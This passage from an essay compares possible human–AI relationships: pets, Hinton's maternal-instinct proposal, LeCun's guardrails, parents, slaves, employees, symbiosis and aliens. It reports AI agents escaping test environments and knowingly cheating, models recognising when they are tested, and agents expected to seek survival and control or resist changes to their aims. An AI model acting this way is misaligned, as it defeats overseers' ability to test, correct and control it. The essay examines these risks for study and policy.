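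Applied unchanged to people, that remedy would be grotesque, because it would mean that people kept by AI should have no children. Unlike pugs, people still have an independent life to go back to. Francione's argument is therefore strongest as a reason not to enter the relationship while people can still grow food, run hospitals and settle disputes without AI. Jones draws a similar lesson from the campfire and recommends what he calls human rewilding, meaning technology that leaves people room to choose, even when their choices are inefficient.

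Comparing people to dogs can make life under AI look either better or worse than it would be. People have wider interests than dogs, so they have more to lose from being kept. A dog that sleeps for half the day on a warm sofa may be missing nothing, but a person living that way might miss her work, her disputes with the council and the prospect of changing anything. People can also explain their interests, which would give a willing keeper a better chance of meeting them. A dog cannot negotiate its terms or understand why it is going to the vet.

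### Growing concern, and the comparison with extinction

Over the last two centuries, many people have become more concerned about animals and have passed laws against cruelty to them. The philosopher Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) persuaded some people that animal suffering counts as much as similar human suffering. A hopeful reader may infer that more advanced minds tend to become kinder to weaker ones.

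People's record with animals is mixed at best, since concern for them has risen while farming has become more intensive. Kateman reports that large producers such as Tyson Foods are experimenting with AI that feeds and monitors animals and controls their behaviour with sounds or electric shocks. He fears that an AI that did exactly what people wanted would make such farming cheaper and leave fewer people on site to object. Concern for animals also grew among people, who feel pain themselves and could recognise it in a whipped horse, so its growth gives no reason to expect the same of an AI that might not feel anything.

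Even severe critics usually rank life as a pet above death. Someone can think that owning an animal means holding total power over it and still consider a pet's life better than what else a misaligned AI might do to people. This is reasonable, but extinction is not the only alternative, and a life worth accepting to escape extinction may not be worth choosing when people have better options.

Singer is more hopeful about an AI that nobody controls. Kateman quotes him as saying that what matters is whether a superintelligent AI is benevolent and wants a better world. People's interests would count in that world, but the interests of animals or AI systems might sometimes outweigh them, and Singer thinks this "would still be a good outcome". Kateman agrees and calls the aim sentient alignment, meaning that an AI should act in the interests of every being that can feel pleasure or pain. He accepts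 that such an AI might close zoos or ban experiments on animals, whatever people preferred.

Singer's benevolent AI would be impartial, unlike a pet owner, who will spend more on her own dog's teeth than on a thousand hens. It would give the hens' interests the weight they deserve, and people could not expect special treatment. It might also decide that people are happiest when they govern themselves and let them do so, in which case they would not be pets. Pettit's objection would still apply, since they would govern themselves only with the AI's permission. Singer, as a utilitarian, would count that as a loss only if it made someone's life worse.

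His hope also assumes an AI that has the right values from the start, which is the hardest thing to obtain. The sovereign AI that Carlsmith describes would need the same. An AI that wants a better world for every sentient creature may want something different from most people, but it would be very closely aligned with one demanding account of morality.

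## Parents, servants and symbiosis as rival models

Singer's benevolent AI would give people no special treatment. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants AI to favour people as strongly as a mother favours her baby. Other writers compare people to parents, slave owners or employers, and some doubt that any familiar relationship fits. These comparisons differ on the five test questions about strength, motives, need, legibility and welfare.

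### The mother and the baby

Hinton often compares AI to a tiger cub. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes his warning that you should worry about a cub unless you can be very sure it won't want to kill you when it grows up. He thinks AI is too useful for people to give up, so they need a way to live with the grown tiger. Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, reports the proposal he made in August 2025 at Ai4, a conference in Las Vegas. His argument goes roughly like this:

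1. Smart AI agents will soon try to stay alive and to get more control.
2. People will not be able to keep systems much smarter than themselves submissive.
3. We know of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and that is a baby controlling its mother.
4. The baby can do this because its mother has instincts, backed by social pressure, to care for it.
5. So developers should build "maternal instincts" into AI.

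In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), Hinton says a mother looks after her baby because she cannot bear the sound of it crying, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and she genuinely cares about it. He adds that she wants the best for her child whatever its abilities, so an AI like her would not hold people's limitations against them.

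An AI that could rewrite its own code might remove such an instinct. Hinton replies that a mother woken by crying may long for sleep but would not want to lose her instincts, because she knows her baby would suffer. This reasoning is sound, since an agent judges changes to itself by its current aims, but it applies to any aim. An AI that wanted only paperclips would refuse to stop wanting them for the same reason. Hinton's argument therefore suggests that care might last once an AI had it, but does not show how to give an AI that care. It also implies that mistakes in its aims would last. An AI that cared about people's safety but not their freedom might resist attempts to make it value freedom, because free people take risks.

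Hinton admits that he does not know how to build the instinct. In a 2026 talk in Toronto, he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far" (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*).

Maternal care evolved because mothers who neglected their babies left fewer descendants. AI developers would have to find some other pressure, and competition for customers mainly rewards systems that seem caring. A species can also survive if two mothers in a hundred abandon their babies, because the other 98 raise theirs, but humanity might have only one AI mother, or a few copies of one. Hinton said only that "most" such AI systems would want to keep the maternal instinct. He expects the caring ones to restrain any that go wrong, which would work only if they were strong enough and did not share the fault.

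Mothers also favour their own children. If two countries each built an AI devoted to their own citizens, each AI might treat the other country's people as a mother would treat a stranger competing with her child for the last dose of medicine. Hinton's proposal would require an AI to regard everyone as its child.

### Dignity and submission

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and a friend of Hinton's, told CNN that this was the wrong framing. She wants AI that preserves "human dignity and human agency". A baby controls its mother only in that it can get her to feed or comfort it. It has no say in where the family lives, and people with no more power than that would have lost control of nearly everything.

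The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that people who leave everything to machines may forget how to run their own civilisation. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) thinks they may also lose the ability to care about anything. Caring takes practice in noticing that something matters, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees and making promises to other people. An assistant that drafts every letter and picks the best option in advance takes away people's chances to practise. Rousse calls this catering and contrasts it with care, which helps people do these things for themselves.

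A defender of Hinton can answer that good mothers do not cater to their children's every wish. The psychologist Alison Gopnik writes in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* that a parent turns a creature who cannot make its own decisions into one who can. Hinton similarly wrote on a slide in Toronto that AI should want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential".

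The difficulty with the parent model is that children grow up. A father lets his daughter fall off her bicycle because she will soon have to ride without him, but an AI that expected always to be the better rider would have less reason to let go. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, points out that caring for someone often means refusing what they ask for. A grown daughter can judge whether her mother was right to refuse, which provides a check on parents. If people never caught up with an AI, they might never be able to judge its refusals.

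Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, welcomed the proposal as a simplified version of his own. TechSpot reports that he wants developers to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. The two most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, and there would be many simpler ones, such as not running people over.

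Hinton and LeCun agree less than they seem to, since Hinton proposed maternal instincts because he thinks submission will fail. LeCun's two guardrails, submission and empathy, can also conflict. If the smoker who is trying to quit orders cigarettes, a submissive machine places the order, while an empathetic one may not. LeCun would have to decide which guardrail takes priority. One advantage of his approach is that a limit on what a machine can do does not depend on the machine wanting to keep it.

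### What 2026 added

In August 2026, after AI agents had escaped from their test environments, Hinton renewed his proposal at a conference. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) quotes him as saying that people might manage to make AI care "because we're still in control". So the mother model still requires human control in the meantime. At the same conference, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel said that the escaped agents were amoral and did not know they were cheating, but METR found that some of them did know. Those agents lacked a strong enough reason to keep the rules, and Hinton's proposal at least addresses that lack.

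ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that in October Hinton compared AI systems that recognise when they are being tested to Volkswagen, which cheated in emissions tests. This is a problem for his own proposal, because a system that had only learned to act like a mother might pass any test of whether it cared.

In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) builds a small version of the idea. He argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, so one network, the "mother", teaches another, the "child", to look after people who become thirsty. The child can bring water, replace poisoned water or do its own task for a reward. Each action gets a score based on the harm it leads to, assuming the child then does its best to avoid further harm. No harm scores 1, leaving someone thirsty scores 0.2 and poisoning someone scores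 0. The child may choose only actions that score at least 0.5 or, if there are none, those with the highest score.

Suppose the water is poisoned and the child has two steps left to help. Giving the water scores 0. Doing its own task scores 0.2, because the child will then have no time to replace the water and serve it. Replacing the water is the only action that scores 1, so the child must do that, however large the reward for its own task. If the child instead multiplied each action's reward by its score, a task worth 100 would come to 20 and beat a replacement worth 10.

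The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. Balogh also proves that if a network's goals and inputs do not depend on what happens to other people, it learns the same behaviour whatever counts as harming them. Care for other people therefore has to come from outside the network's own goals.

The world in these experiments is tiny, and Balogh did not test a child more capable than its mother. He also has no general result showing that the child would choose to keep the rule, which Hinton's maternal model requires. The rule works because the child cannot override it, so in that respect the experiments support LeCun's guardrails more than Hinton's model.

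### People as the parents

Hinton too has compared training an AI to bringing up a child. Glavcom's *Хрещений батько ШІ попередив про появу розумніших за людину істот* reports that he asked whether anyone would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers, and concluded that developers should choose training data with similar care. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that language models are not beings and only imitate the language of beings. His objection does not defeat the advice, because developers have even more reason to choose training data carefully if a model imitates it.

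Children also come to their upbringing ready to help others. Christian describes the psychologist Felix Warneken's research, in which eighteen-month-olds saw an adult with full hands struggling to open a door and helped without being asked. Parents can build on this readiness, but developers would have to create it in AI. Müller rejects the comparison for the related reason that AI agents, unlike children, are not growing into moral agents.

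Parents who rely on rewards run into the same trouble as the developers whose boat circled for points. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her younger brother use the toilet, and she began force-feeding the boy water. But Christian observes that parents use rewards as a short-term tactic within a relationship that rests on other things, whereas much of AI training consists of rewards.

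Even a good upbringing leaves children free to reject what their parents taught them. Gopnik considers this a strength, because each generation faces new conditions and needs new goals and values to meet them. The same freedom is much less reassuring in an AI, which might be able to act without its developers' permission and might not share basic human needs. A daughter who rejects her parents' politics has only one vote, and she still needs clean air as they do.

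The roboticist Hans Moravec accepted this consequence in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and expected them to succeed us, as children succeed their parents. Most parents hope their children will outlive them and do better than they did. But parents die whether or not they have children, while humanity has no fixed lifespan, so machines that replaced people could cut humanity's future short. Parents also care who their heirs are. If the machines had no experiences, nobody would inherit the world, and if their only goal was to make paperclips, few people would take comfort in having made them.

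### Slaves and employees

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that robots are property and that people should not build robots to which they would owe anything. Her title describes how people should treat machines that have no interests of their own. It does not endorse slavery, which wronged people who had such interests. The comparison offers little guidance on keeping a powerful AI obedient, because slaves had their own aims and their owners controlled them with violence. Bryson's reasons would not support her conclusion if someone built a machine that could suffer.

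In *Pets, Aliens, Spirits, and Slaves* (The Technium), the writer Kevin Kelly objects to the slave model because, like Darling, he worries that people who mistreat machines will also mistreat one another.

Hired workers are a more promising comparison, because they often want different things from their employers and still do good work. LeCun, quoted in Futurism, asks why people should feel threatened by leading machines smarter than themselves when political and business leaders already have staff smarter than they are. But a president's cleverest adviser cannot copy himself, and if he tried to seize power, many equally clever people could stop him. Pay, law and reputation also give him reasons to stay loyal, and it is unclear whether any of these would work on an AI.

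Paying the paperclip machine worked only because it wanted something money could buy and was too weak to take it without paying. Developers do not yet know whether today's models want anything enough to work for it.

Legal deterrence depends on what a wrongdoer stands to lose. Suppose an accountant could steal £50,000 but has a 30% chance of getting caught and losing a career worth £400,000. Her expected loss is £120,000, so she has reason to be honest even if she is entirely selfish. An AI that expects its developer to retire it next month has no career to lose. The threat of deleting one copy may not deter it either if other copies will carry on with its aims.

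Reputation could restrain an AI more than it restrains a person. If customers would abandon every copy of a model after one copy stole from them, and the copies shared a goal, a copy that stole would put the others' work toward that goal at risk. But this works only if customers also find out about the theft and can manage without the model. A firm that had dismissed its accountants and forgotten how to do the books might keep the AI anyway.

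Employers also depend on moral teaching they did not provide. Many workers would not steal even if nobody could catch them, because their families and schools taught them that it was wrong. Contracts can leave a lot out for the same reason. The employee comparison therefore depends on much of the value alignment that it seems to make unnecessary.

### Symbiosis

Friederich uses "symbiosis" for a political arrangement that benefits both people and machines. In biology, the word covers any long and close association between species, including parasitism, and a single association can shift between mutual benefit and parasitism.

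Many fungi live in plant roots and supply phosphorus in return for sugar. Suppose a plant gives its fungus 10 units of sugar a day. In poor soil, the extra phosphorus lets the plant make 25 more units, so it gains 15. Then a farmer spreads fertiliser, and the plant can get most of its phosphorus without the fungus. The fungus behaves as it did before, but its phosphorus now lets the plant make only 4 more units, so the plant loses 6.

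A similar shift could happen with AI. A student who has no teacher may learn a lot from an AI that explains every step of her homework. Once she knows enough to work alone, the same explanations may deprive her of practice. Symbiosis is a useful comparison for present systems because it can describe this change without assuming that the AI turned against her, or even that it has motives.

Partners in nature often stay helpful because they would lose something by cheating. A reef fish lets a smaller fish clean off its parasites, and swims away if the cleaner bites it instead. People can similarly drop a bad chatbot for a better one, provided they notice the harm, but they may not notice the harm in flattery because it feels pleasant. A shared fate can also keep partners cooperative. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but now pass from mother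 to child inside the egg, so they gain nothing by killing the child. An AI that could move to other computers would not share its users' fate in this way.

### Aliens

People who compare AI to aliens deny that it shares any human motives. Kelly finds the idea attractive because a collaborator who thinks differently may see what people miss, though he expects such a mind's reactions to keep surprising us. The comparison is a useful warning against reading feelings into a model's words as we would into a friend's.

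Unlike an alien, AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and people grade their answers. Developers have shaped their motives, however imperfectly, so these systems may resemble us more than a visitor from another planet would. Even a true alien would be somewhat predictable. If Hinton is right that almost any capable agent will try to survive and gain control, we could foresee the most dangerous parts of an alien's behavior without knowing its ultimate goals.

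### How a comparison steers policy

Lawmakers and courts often deal with new technology by comparing it to something familiar. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Maas (2023) collects 55 comparisons for AI and describes what each one draws policymakers' attention to. He notes that lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and that these comparisons have very different implications for whether the weapons are legal.

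Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers. A legislator who thinks of it as an animal will ask who was responsible for it and perhaps whether it deserves protection from abuse. If she sees it as a slave, she will want its owner to have full control and will give it no standing. If she sees it as a hired agent, she will look at incentives and at gaps in its instructions. If she sees it as humanity's child, she may ask what its makers owe it and what example they set. If she sees it as an alien, she will worry about deception and about what nobody can understand about it. These concerns are all reasonable, but a legislator who uses only one comparison may miss most of them.

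The effect has limits. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured policing and punishment more than people who read about it as a "virus", though most of the second group favoured them too. A comparison may matter more once it is written into law, because courts keep applying it after the technology changes. A law based on Hinton's comparison of AI to a mother would be especially risky if it relaxed human control before anyone had shown that an AI cared about people.

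The table compares these analogies with what people know or expect about advanced AI. The relationship between parents and children is the only human one in it where the weaker party normally becomes the stronger.

| Comparison | Which party is stronger? | Who or what shaped the motives? | Does each need the other? | Can each read the other? | Whose welfare counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working animals | People | People, by breeding and training | Yes | Partly | Both, though people often neglect the animals' |
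| People as pets | AI | AI might reshape people | People need AI, which may want only company | AI reads people better | People's, if their keeper is fond of them |
| AI as mother | AI | Evolution in mothers, developers in AI | People need AI | AI reads people better | People's first |
| AI as child | People, then AI | Evolution and upbringing in children, training in AI | The child needs its parents at first | Fairly well in families | Both |
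| Slaves | The owner | Owners use force on slaves but design machines | The owner needs the work | Partly, since slaves have reason to hide their aims | Both, though owners deny it; only people's if machines feel nothing |
| Employees | Neither, if the law works | Mostly family and school | Yes | Fairly well | Both |
| Symbiosis | Varies | Natural selection | Yes, until conditions change | Often no motives to read | Selection favours survival, not welfare |
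| Aliens | Unknown | Nothing human | No | No | Unknown |
| Advanced AI | People now, perhaps AI later | Developers, largely through human writing | Yes now, perhaps only people later | People read AI poorly, and AI may read people well | People's, and AI's if it has any |
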